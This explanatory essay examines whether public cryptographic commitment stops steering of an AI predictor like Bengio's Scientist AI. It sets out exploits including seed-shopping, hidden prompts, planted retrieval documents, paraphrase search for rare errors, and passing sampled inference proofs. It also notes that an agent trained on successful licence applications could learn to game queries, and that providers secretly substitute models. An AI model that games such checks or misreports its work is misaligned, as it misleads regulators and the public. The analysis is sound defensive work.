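# How a committed AI predictor can still be steered: question wording, choice of questions and choice of model

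## Predictors, priors and public commitments

An AI predictor is an AI system that returns the probability of a statement, given stated conditions. A doctor might ask one how likely a drug is to damage the liver of a patient over sixty, and get a number such as 0.04 rather than advice. Researchers hope to use predictors for forecasting, scientific work and safety checks on other AI systems, and public authorities could come to base decisions on them. It would then matter who controls the number, because the company that builds a predictor, or the official who runs it, may have a stake in the answer.

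One safeguard is public commitment. The builder fixes the predictor and everything that went into it, and publishes evidence of having done so, before anyone knows which questions it will be asked. Any later change can then be detected. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's analysis plan before seeing its results. After the commitment, people can still choose how to word a question, which questions to ask, and which predictor to use if several builders have committed one. Someone steers a committed predictor by making one of these choices because of the answer or decision it will produce.

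Suppose a regulator will license a new pesticide only if the predictor puts the probability of groundwater contamination below 2%. The honest answer is 3%, so the regulator should refuse. The manufacturer wants the licence, and would get it if the prediction were just over one percentage point lower.

### From prior to posterior

The 3% comes from a short calculation, shown here with invented figures. Suppose there are only two theories about the pesticide. In the breakdown theory, soil bacteria destroy the compound before it sinks far, while in the persistence theory, it survives long enough to reach the water table. A predictor's hypothesis space is the set of explanations it can consider, which here has two members.

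A theory's prior is its probability before the data come in. Suppose the priors are 75% for breakdown and 25% for persistence, perhaps because most related compounds break down. The data come from one field trial, in which the test wells stayed clean. That result is 90% likely if the compound breaks down and, say, 30% likely if it persists, since the wells could stay clean by luck.

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. It multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the data under that theory, and then divides by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one:

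P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

| Theory | Prior | Probability of a clean trial | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| Persistence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.10 |

The last column shows the posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. The clean trial lowered the probability of the persistence theory from 25% to 10%.

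A Bayesian predictor makes a forecast by averaging the predictions of all the theories it considers, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose contamination has a probability of 1% if the breakdown theory is right and 21% if the persistence theory is right. With posteriors of 0.90 for breakdown and 0.10 for persistence, the predictor reports 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.21 = 0.03, or 3%, rather than the 1% it would report if it used only the likelier theory.

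The forecast is quite sensitive to its inputs. With a prior of 10% for persistence instead of 25%, the same trial gives a forecast of about 1.7%, and the pesticide gets its licence. If someone tampers with the data by entering the one clean trial twice, as though it were two independent trials, the forecast is again about 1.7%, because a clean trial and the change of prior each triple the odds in favour of breakdown. Dropping the persistence theory from the hypothesis space is cruder and brings the forecast down to 1%. It is also the hardest of the three changes to undo, because a theory that starts at zero probability stays at zero whatever is later found in the wells.

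### The Scientist AI proposal

The most developed plan for a predictor of this kind is called Scientist AI. Its lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who worries that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals, could escape human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Its world model generates theories that explain the observations and weights them by their posterior probability. Its inference machine then answers questions by averaging over those theories, as in the pesticide calculation but with a far larger hypothesis space.

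There are too many theories for anyone to set the priors by hand, so Bengio and colleagues use a rule that favours simplicity. The prior of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down "in some chosen language". In the standard version, each extra bit halves the prior. Once the language, data and theories are fixed, every properly posed query has one correct probability, and training pushes the inference machine towards it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a safety feature, because a system with only one correct output has no room to select another to influence the world.

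The choice of language is a weakness, and the 2025 proposal leaves it open. In the pesticide example, prior odds of three to one correspond to a difference of about 1.6 bits in the lengths of the two theories, and odds of nine to one to about 3.2 bits. Switching to a language that needs 1.6 more bits to express persistence, relative to breakdown, is therefore enough to turn the refusal into a licence. Real theories are far longer than that, and two sensible languages can easily differ by more than 1.6 bits. It would take much more data than one field trial to outweigh the difference.

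A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), defines the predictor more exactly, as a function. Its input is a query, which pairs a statement y with a context x. Its output, written Q(y | x), is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the posterior probability of y given x. In the pesticide case, y could be the statement that the compound will exceed the legal limit in groundwater within ten years, and x the condition that the regulator grants the licence and farmers follow the label. If x left out the licence, a high answer would lead the regulator to refuse it, which would keep the product off the fields and prevent the predicted contamination. Bengio and colleagues deal with such feedback by treating the release of a prediction as an intervention in the world, whose effects the predictor can itself estimate.

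The function is stateless, meaning its output depends only on the current query. An operator therefore cannot bias an answer by asking leading questions beforehand. Anything meant to influence the answer has to appear in the query, where an auditor can read it.

The training objective reaches its minimum only when Q matches the posterior on every query, and the procedure must never reward a predictor for what its answers bring about after release. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior an honest target in the sense that the prior, the class of models and the data determine the answer, and preferences about its consequences play no part. An honest answer can still be wrong. The 3% for the pesticide is honest because it follows from the prior and the data, whatever happens to the groundwater.

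The data also need preparation, because much of what people write is mistaken or self-serving. The design separates direct observations from records of what people said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The training data would record that the company made the declaration on a certain date, and the predictor would separately estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Claims in a pesticide manufacturer's brochure would be handled the same way.

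Ordinary code around the predictor, here called deployment software, sends it queries and determines what to release. Bengio and colleagues call this code the scaffold. It can pass on the predictor's number or withhold it. For example, it can first query the predictor about how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and return no prediction if the increase reaches a threshold. Any goals in the overall system are supposed to be in this software, under explicit criteria that people can audit. The regulator's 2% rule also belongs there, and the predictor only supplies the 3% figure.

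This design is still mostly a goal. No computer can work out the exact posterior over so large a space of theories, so a neural network has to approximate it, and the 2026 paper says that in practice the network will never represent a fully consistent set of probabilities. The paper also states what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing the system. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the two governments are putting in 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero will spend partly on researchers and computing infrastructure.

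The assumption in the 2026 paper that matters most for steering is about the inputs. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral prior, meaning a broad one that does not favour theories for their practical effects, and data that nobody has selected to produce a particular result. They think selecting data in this way would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not try to rule it out. They treat as a separate concern the possibility that someone engineers the prior or the data collection so that the honest posterior itself leads to harm. Their safety argument does not cover that case and could not easily do so, because a predictor with a doctored prior can pass every test of honesty. It faithfully reports what follows from its prior, which in the pesticide example would be 1.7%.

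### Committing with a hash

Public commitment partly addresses this concern. Someone who wants to doctor a prior in favour of one pesticide has to know that the pesticide matters. If the builder must fix the prior, the hypothesis space, the data and the trained network before the manufacturer applies for a licence, tailoring them to the application becomes much harder. A promise to do this gives little assurance by itself, so the builder needs a way to prove later that nothing has changed.

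Cryptography has a standard tool for this, the commitment scheme. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files that produce the same string in any feasible amount of computing time, so the string can be used to identify the file.

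To commit, the builder joins the file to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash somewhere that it cannot later edit, such as a newspaper or a public register. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a study of cryptographic certificates for AI models, gives two properties that any such scheme must have: hiding, which means that the published hash reveals nothing about the file, and binding, which means that the builder cannot feasibly show that two different files match the same hash.

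The random number keeps the contents of the committed file hidden. Suppose the builder committed to a file that contained only the prior for the persistence theory, as a whole percentage. A manufacturer could hash all 101 possibilities from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. With 256 random bits added to the file, the manufacturer would have to try about 10^77 combinations for each percentage.

To open the commitment, the builder hands over the file and the random number. The verifier, who may be the regulator, a court or a rival company, computes the hash again and compares it with the published string. If the two match, this is the file the builder committed to. If they differ, the builder has changed something or is presenting the wrong file, and the verifier rejects it. The verifier does not need to trust the builder for this step. However, the check does not show whether the prior in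 the file was reasonable, so somebody has to read the file to judge that.

A trained network can contain billions of parameters, and a verifier may want to check only some of them. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, uses a Merkle tree to allow this. The builder hashes each piece of the model separately, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single string, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the builder to every piece. To open one piece out of a million, the builder reveals that piece and about twenty hashes along its path to the root. PrivaDE publishes one root for the model's parameters and another for the input data, and both stay fixed during an audit.

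A hash of the finished network doesn't show what it was trained on. The builder could commit to an honest dataset and to a network trained on something else. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this with commitments made as training proceeds. The trainer keeps a transcript of the training steps, with fingerprints of the data and parameters, and others can challenge individual steps. The data fingerprints are cryptographic hashes. The parameter fingerprints are of a different type, which a verifier can later use to link a saved copy of the model to the transcript.

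The regulator also needs to know that the answer it receives comes from the committed network. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and could then quietly use another on its customers. The remedy is to tie each answer to the commitment. If the model is a trade secret, the company can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer came from the committed model but doesn't reveal the model. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a way to do this for public models. The publisher submits the architecture and weights to a trusted registrar, who checks them and publishes an identifier before any requests arrive. A client can then have an untrusted party run the model and still check that the claimed output matches the registered computation.

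The order of events matters as much as the cryptography. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification procedure in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to its model. Binding then prevents the company from switching models after the audit, but not from building a model to suit the audit. For the pesticide, the safe order is for the builder to commit first, the manufacturer to apply next, and the regulator to submit its query last. The predictor returns 3%, the verifier confirms that the committed network produced that figure, and the manufacturer does not get its licence under the 2% rule.

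## The argument that commitment prevents steering

If public commitment works as intended, the manufacturer can do nothing after the commitment to bring the 3% below 2%. Spelled out, the argument for this has four premises:

1. The committed object fixes an answer to every query.
2. The answer depends on the event in question and not on the words that describe it.
3. The decision at hand settles which queries people ask.
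4. There is only one committed model.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody can influence the answers after the commitment. The licensing decision requires the probability of one event, contamination above the legal limit. The predictor gives the same answer however that event is described, and there is no other model to consult.

This reasoning is valid, so steering is possible only if a premise is false. A manufacturer can lower the number by rewording the question only if the answer depends on the wording, contrary to premise 2. It can ask about the next five years because the answer for ten was too high only if the decision leaves open which question to ask, contrary to premise 3. If several builders have committed predictors, premise 4 is false, and the manufacturer can look for one that gives an answer below 2%.

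A builder can commit only to a file of weights, the numbers inside a trained neural network, and producing an answer takes more than weights. This casts doubt on Premise 1, which looks like the safest of the four because the exact posterior has only one value for each query.

### What counts as steering

A choice that the commitment leaves open counts as steering only if someone makes it because of the answer or decision it will produce. This condition excludes honest mistakes. Suppose an operator loads an outdated soil map, the answer falls to 1.8%, and the manufacturer gets a licence it should not have. This is not steering if the operator would have loaded the same map had it raised the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a real error of this kind. A bug in Anthropic's service kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, the word fragments that a language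 model writes one at a time, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, but it did not favour anyone.

Clarifying a question is deliberate and can be entirely proper. "Groundwater contamination" could mean any trace of the compound or a concentration above the legal limit, and the regulator has to pick one before the predictor can give a useful answer. Picking the legal limit because the statute uses it is clarification, but if the manufacturer proposes that limit only after learning that it gives a lower number, the manufacturer is steering, even though the final query is identical. A useful test is whether the person would have made the same choice if it had moved the answer the other way.

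Outsiders can rarely apply that test, since it depends on motives. They can, however, measure how much room for steering there is. Let S be the set of choices that the commitment leaves open and that the regulator would accept, and let a(s) be the answer that choice s produces. The range of reachable answers is

R = max a(s) − min a(s), taken over all s in S

Without the restriction to acceptable choices, the manufacturer could replace the question with one about whether the pesticide will turn into gold, and nearly every predictor would have a range close to 1.

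If the acceptable choices give answers from 1.8% to 4.1%, the range is 2.3 percentage points, and the manufacturer could get the licence because the lowest answer is below 2%. A range of the same width from 2.5% to 4.8% would not help the manufacturer. If the range is zero, nobody can steer the answer. A wide range shows that steering is possible, but not that anyone has done it.

Several parties may be able to make these choices. The manufacturer or official who asks the question can choose its wording and conditions. Whoever configures the deployment software controls what it adds to the query and which answers it releases. The developer may keep control of settings that it never committed. Another AI system may also write the queries, for example an agent that prepares licence applications. If its training rewarded successful applications, it could learn to write queries that get low answers,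 even if nobody intended it to. This would still fit the definition, because the training would have selected those queries for their effect.

The predictor itself is not on this list because it is a stateless function and does not choose the queries it receives. Its answers could still be biased, for instance if the developer trained it to favour one company's products, but that bias would be in the committed file from the start. Most steering would come from adversarial queries and people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, and the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues does not cover either.

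### What a commitment to the weights leaves open

Even ordinary computer arithmetic casts doubt on premise 1. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers ran the same prompt 1,000 times through the language model Qwen-3-235B, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

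The effect on a predictor depends on how it produces its number. If the network outputs a probability directly, rounding should change only digits far past the decimal point, which matters when the answer lies almost exactly on the 2% line. If it writes out its reasoning first, one different token near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different number. On fixed hardware, engineers can remove much of this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order every time.

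Most language-model services also add randomness on purpose. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one using random numbers and settings such as the temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore include the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed in a full specification, so a hash of the weights covers only part of it.

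Seeds could matter a great deal for Scientist AI, which can either return the network's estimate directly or sample a small set of possible explanations and average over them. Bengio and colleagues use the symbol Q for both outputs, so a builder who commits to "the predictor" without naming the mode can still choose between them.

The averaging mode adds another choice, the random seed. Suppose, as a simplification, that the predictor draws ten explanations in proportion to their posterior probabilities and averages their predictions. Each draw has a 90% chance of being the breakdown theory, which gives a 1% probability of contamination, and a 10% chance of being the persistence theory, which gives 21%. Over many runs the average is the correct 3%. But in about 35% of runs (0.9^10), all ten draws are the breakdown theory and the predictor returns 1%. A manufacturer that can choose the seed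 therefore needs about three tries, on average, to get the 1% answer that secures its licence.

More draws make it harder to find a seed that gives a very low answer. With 100 draws, about one seed in 42 gives an answer below 2%, and with 1,000 draws, fewer than one in a hundred million does. With ten draws, the possible answers run from 1% to 21%, but only about one seed in ten billion gives 21%, because every draw has to be the persistence theory. A regulator would therefore learn more from the range of answers over the number of seeds that someone could feasibly test.

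The builder could also fix the seed, but it matters who picks it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving which model gave an answer, derives the seed from a number the client supplies, which protects the client against a dishonest server. In the pesticide case, however, the client may be the manufacturer, who could try different numbers until one gave 1%. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the server contribute a number too, but expressly offers no protection against a server that keeps trying new ones. It would be safer to hold a public draw after the builder has committed and the manufacturer has submitted its final query.

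Operators usually put a system prompt, a standing block of instructions, ahead of each query. An instruction to give little weight to unreplicated studies could change the pesticide answer without appearing in the query the regulator sees. Song includes hidden prompts in the commitment, along with the weights, number formats and sampling rule. The regulator can then verify that the prompt has not changed since the commitment, though its contents can stay secret.

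Retrieved documents are harder to fix in advance. A predictor may search for recent groundwater studies and add what it finds to the query. The builder can commit to the search program but not to what people will publish later. The manufacturer could therefore put favourable reports online after the commitment. Song makes no guarantee about the truth of material from outside tools. The builder could instead commit to a stored copy of a document collection, but the predictor would then miss genuine new evidence, such as a contaminated well that inspectors found last month.

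Thresholds are not part of the predictor. After seeing the answer, a regulator can raise the limit from 2% to 4% and grant the licence without changing the prediction. A commitment meant to protect the decision must therefore include the limit. It must also include the threshold at which the deployment software withholds a risky answer, because lowering that threshold can block an unwelcome prediction.

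The deployment software may also have to choose which number to publish when a forecast is self-fulfilling. If the forecast is about a run on a bank, for example, several different numbers could each prove correct once published. Bengio and colleagues have the software choose by explicit, audited criteria, which the builder would also have to commit to.

So premise 1 is false if the builder commits only to the weights. It is true, or very nearly true, if the builder also commits to the software, settings, prompts, documents and thresholds, and if nobody with a stake in the answer can pick the seed.

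### Checking that the committed model answered

A complete commitment is of little use if a different model answers the query. Researchers have studied this problem mainly because a company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly running a smaller one, or a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

The simplest way to check which model a service is running is to examine its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether the service's outputs follow the same distribution as the claimed model's. The team trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of quantized versions of the same models, and the classifiers scored around 50%, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or substitute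 another model only some of the time. An honest provider can fail such tests too, because they compare a service with one reference configuration, so an innocent change of set-up looks like a substitution (*CertClaim*, 2026).

Steering is even harder to detect with a test of average behaviour. A provider that wants to save money has to cheat on a large share of requests, but someone who wants one pesticide licensed needs only a single false answer, which such a test is very unlikely to find.

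An outsider who has the weights can do better by running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method in which the provider and the verifier share a seed. The verifier runs the query and the reply through its own copy of the model, works out which token the model should have chosen at each position, and scores how far the actual token falls short. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. The check takes fairly little computing time, because a model can process a finished reply several times faster than it can write one. However, the method combines scores over many tokens, since one token rarely provides enough evidence. The difference between "3%" and "1%" may be a single token, so the verifier would have to examine that token separately.

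If the weights are secret, the regulator can use trusted hardware or cryptographic proof. Trusted hardware runs the model in a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran. This is fast, but the regulator has to trust the chip's maker.

A proof of inference does not require that trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how it works. The prover writes the model's computation as equations over a finite set of numbers, such as the integers modulo a prime, and commits to the intermediate values. Random challenges then test whether the equations hold. For example, each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a procedure called sumcheck checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left. A cheating prover is almost certain to be caught. For functions that are awkward to write as equations,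 the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs. All this takes a lot of computing time because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, using arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

Proving times have fallen quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg reports 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model, on newer hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on a 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes a verifier about 17 seconds to check.

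*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the prover's time to milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, but its guarantee no longer depends only on cryptographic assumptions.

| Method | Main requirement or limit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | The verifier needs the weights, the full query and the seed | One pass over the finished reply |
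| Trusted hardware (figures from Song) | The verifier must trust the chip maker | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput |
| Sable (Solberg) | Suits open weights, since repeated proofs would leak secret ones | 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | Hides the weights, but is still a prototype | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Hides weights and prompts, but tolerates some false tokens | About 103 times as long as the reply, for a small model |

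The multiples have different baselines and are only roughly comparable. Sable and FlashProve-Next are also single-author preprints, and the figures are the authors' own.

A fifty- or hundredfold overhead is too much for every reply of a busy chatbot, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, selected after the provider has committed to them. A regulator with a few important questions can afford to have every answer proved. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so a thousand queries about the pesticide would cost about $64. Anthropic also suggests its system for regulators who allow only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

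The proofs' limited coverage is a more serious problem than their price. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far too few for a pesticide dossier, and Infobae reports that it covers only deterministic decoding. FlashProve and Sable also prove an integer version of the model, which uses whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point arithmetic. This version can behave differently from the original, and in Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text the two agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A builder free to answer with either version could choose between two predictors, so it should commit to the integer version and serve only that.

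FlashProve-Next keeps the original arithmetic but checks only a sample of the computation. At Song's default settings, a provider can replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save on computation, because such companies usually have to change much more than that. But someone who changes "3%" to "1%" at the end of a long reply might change only one token. Sable would catch this, because its proof covers every token exactly.

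Even an exact proof covers only one answer. If the manufacturer asked the committed predictor 200 differently worded questions and submitted the answer it liked best, all 200 answers could have valid proofs.

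## Asking the same question in different words

Premise 2 is that the answer depends on the event in question and not on the words that describe it. This is true of an exact posterior, which assigns a weight to every way the world could turn out. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Two paraphrases are true in exactly the same worlds, so they have the same probability. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how language models handle numerical comparisons, likewise states that a perfect world model would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings.

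The regulator could ask whether the pesticide "will contaminate groundwater within ten years" or "will pollute groundwater within ten years". If the statute defines both words as exceeding the legal limit, the two questions mean the same thing, and the exact posterior gives 3% for both. But the committed predictor might return 3.5% for "contaminate" and 1.5% for "pollute". The manufacturer could then submit the second wording, and the regulator would grant the licence after receiving a valid proof that the committed network produced 1.5%.

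The invariance argument assumes that the predictor recognises paraphrases. Scientist AI would have to learn to do this, because Bengio and colleagues give every sentence its own true-or-false variable, and nothing in the notation makes two variables agree. If the posterior leaves some doubt about whether y and y′ mean the same thing, their probabilities can differ, but only within a limit:

|P(y) − P(y′)| ≤ P(exactly one of y and y′ is true)

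A gap of two percentage points therefore requires a probability of at least 2% that the pesticide contaminates groundwater without polluting it, or the reverse. That much doubt is hard to justify if the query quotes the statute, but may be reasonable if it doesn't.

### Why a real predictor's answers vary

A neural network takes a string of tokens and computes a number. Two wordings of the same question are different strings, so only training can make them give the same number, and no real training run removes every error. The errors that matter for the licence also carry only a small penalty in training. The 2026 Scientist AI paper leaves the exact training objective open, but a common measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Answering 1.5% when the correct probability is 3%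 would be enough to reverse the regulator's decision, but it adds only 0.015², or 0.000225, to the expected score. For comparison, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.152 for a forecaster built on the language model GPT-5.1.

The same gap can appear without any arithmetic error if the predictor is unsure what a word means. Environmental scientists often use "contamination" for any unnatural presence of a substance and "pollution" only for a presence that does harm. A predictor trained on their papers may give weight to several readings of each word. Suppose "contaminate" has a 90% chance of referring to the legal limit, which the compound has a 3% chance of exceeding, and a 10% chance of referring to any trace, which has an 8% chance of being present. The answer is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 8% = 3.5%. If "pollute" has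 a 40% chance of referring to the legal limit and a 60% chance of referring to actual harm, which has a 0.5% chance of occurring, the answer is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 1.5%.

Bengio and colleagues call their standard for handling ambiguity semantic coverage. A predictor has it for a family of queries if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading, unless the data logically rule that reading out. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer. Both answers above meet this standard, since the legal-limit reading has 90% of the weight in one and 40% in the other. So a predictor can have semantic coverage and still give different answers to paraphrases.

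When the deployment software checks an answer for harm, semantic coverage errs on the safe side, because a possible hazardous reading raises the estimated harm. A licence applicant can exploit the same property to lower an estimate by choosing a word that can also mean a rarer event. The regulator can prevent this particular trick by quoting the statutory definition in the query.

A network may also treat a question's wording as evidence. People who ask "Is it not true that...?" usually expect a yes, and a model trained on human text can learn that association. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses neutral forms such as "Is it false that...?" because a question with "not" in it can make a model more likely to agree with the questioner.

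Scientist AI's training data should weaken such associations, because every remark in the data is attributed to a speaker, while the query is a bare statement. Bengio and colleagues also expect an effect they call semantic anchoring, in which the predictor learns what a factual statement means from everything the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and claims by many authors. One shared meaning compresses all this evidence better than several separate ones, so learning should favour it.

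This is a decent but informal reason to expect small gaps between common paraphrases, and Bengio and colleagues say that developers should test it in any real implementation. They suggest comparing pairs of queries that differ in one respect, such as by paraphrase or translation. The paper reports no such tests and sets no threshold for passing them.

### Looking for the rare error

The paper's accuracy claim is about queries drawn from a distribution, the one that actual use of the predictor produces. It assumes that as training continues, the network misses the posterior by more than a small margin on a shrinking share of those queries. If λ is the distribution, Q_t the predictor after t training steps and δ_t a margin that also shrinks, the assumption is

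λ(|Q_t(y | x) − P(y | x)| > δ_t) → 0

This allows large errors on rare queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some of these queries. Someone who tries many wordings and keeps the most favourable answer is searching for them.

Suppose 1% of the acceptable wordings of the pesticide question give an answer below 2%. A manufacturer that picks one wording at random will almost always get a refusal. If it tries 200, the chance that at least one gives an answer below 2% is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only one wording in a thousand works, the chance is 18% with 200 tries and over 99% with 5,000, and another language model could write 5,000 wordings cheaply. These figures treat the errors as independent. Similar wordings probably share errors, which would slow down a random search, but a manufacturer could search faster by revising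 the wordings that have given the lowest answers so far.

The paper keeps the distribution λ the same throughout training, so λ doesn't account for how a manufacturer's search adapts to the finished network's errors, even if the real use it describes includes manufacturers who search. The regulator also sees a very unrepresentative sample, because even if 99% of the manufacturer's queries get accurate answers, the manufacturer submits an inaccurate one.

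Bengio and colleagues make a separate claim, called epistemic caution, about confident mistakes. At level ρ, an answer is a failure on the low side if it is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. Both conditions can hold only if the posterior is more than twice the answer. In the pesticide case, the posterior of 3% is exactly twice the answer of 1.5%, so the answer is not a failure at any level, even though it changes the decision.

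Their safety argument doesn't help here either. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors, so isolated mistakes don't undermine it, but a single error is enough to get a pesticide licensed.

### Gains, losses and lists of causes

People's judgements change with wording too, and language models learn from text that people wrote. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most took the certain option. Other participants read the same choice described in deaths, and most of them took the gamble. Their options were 400 people dying for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

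Both versions state the same probabilities, so the wording changed what the participants preferred, not how likely they thought each outcome was. A predictor that only returns probabilities doesn't choose between options, but an AI system that gives advice does. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven language models on high-stakes decisions with outcomes worded as gains or losses. In a follow-up with three of the models, the researchers rewrote 32 scenarios in conversational language and ran each version three times. The advice differed substantially more between the gain and loss versions than between repeated runs of the same version. This is one argument for having the predictor supply the 3% and leaving the decision to a fixed rule.

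The framing can still affect the predictor's answer in another way. The manufacturer could ask whether groundwater will stay within the legal limit, which negates the original statement rather than paraphrasing it. The honest answer is 97%. If the predictor returns 98.5%, the manufacturer can subtract that from 100% to get the 1.5% it wanted.

Other framing effects do concern probability itself. According to support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events. Each description has a degree of support, s, that reflects the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

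P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to judge a category as more likely when it is described by its parts. For example, they judge death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" to be more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same event.

A manufacturer could use this by listing the ways groundwater could stay clean, asking whether the compound will exceed the limit or stay below it "because bacteria break it down, clay holds it back, farmers use little of it, or for any other reason". If the support starts at 3 for contamination and 97 for clean groundwater, and the list doubles the latter, the judged probability of contamination falls from 3% to 3 / (3 + 194), or about 1.5%. An environmental group could raise the judged probability by listing the ways the compound might reach the water. As long as each list ends with "any other", it covers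 the same event as the short description, so the exact posterior stays at 3%.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the human pattern by noise instead. In its model, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases, and they misread each case with a small probability d. An event with true probability P then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2d)P + d. Because every estimate includes the added d, the estimates for a category's n parts exceed the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d on average. The model also predicts that the average estimates for an event and its negation add up to 1, and people's judgements show both patterns.

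Averaging many estimates would not remove this bias, because d shifts the average. The shift is upwards for a rare event, so if d were 1%, the pesticide's 3% would become 3.9%. This noise would hurt the manufacturer, unlike the effect of its list under support theory.

Language models resemble people in some of these respects. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that when GPT-4 and other models of that period judged the same probability repeatedly, their answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 100%. An answer near 3% may therefore be steadier than one near 50%, but a small change is enough to move it across the 2% line. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models read probability words much as people do, but that the values they give to opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" do not always add up to 100%.

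### How much wording changes AI forecasts

Few researchers have directly measured how much recent AI forecasters' answers change when a question is paraphrased. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) describe the obvious test of asking the forecaster both wordings separately and comparing the answers, but they tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. The more recent evidence comes from tests that use logically related questions or add irrelevant information to a question.

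Yuan and colleagues tested their GPT-5.1 forecaster, which can search the news, on 1,587 questions that the benchmark ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. Another model wrote related versions of each question, and the forecaster answered each version separately. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. The average squared gap between their sum and 1 was 0.047, the same as if every pair missed by about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, it was 0.224, equivalent to a miss of about 47 points. A few very large misses could account for much of this, and the averages don't show how large the misses are on questions with answers near 3%.

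Chance probably explains a little under half of the combined error on negations and larger sets. Ten independent runs should remove nine-tenths of any squared error that comes from chance, and averaging ten runs reduced the combined error by about 42%. The error that isn't due to chance recurs each time the forecaster gets the same version of the question, perhaps partly because different words lead it to different news articles.

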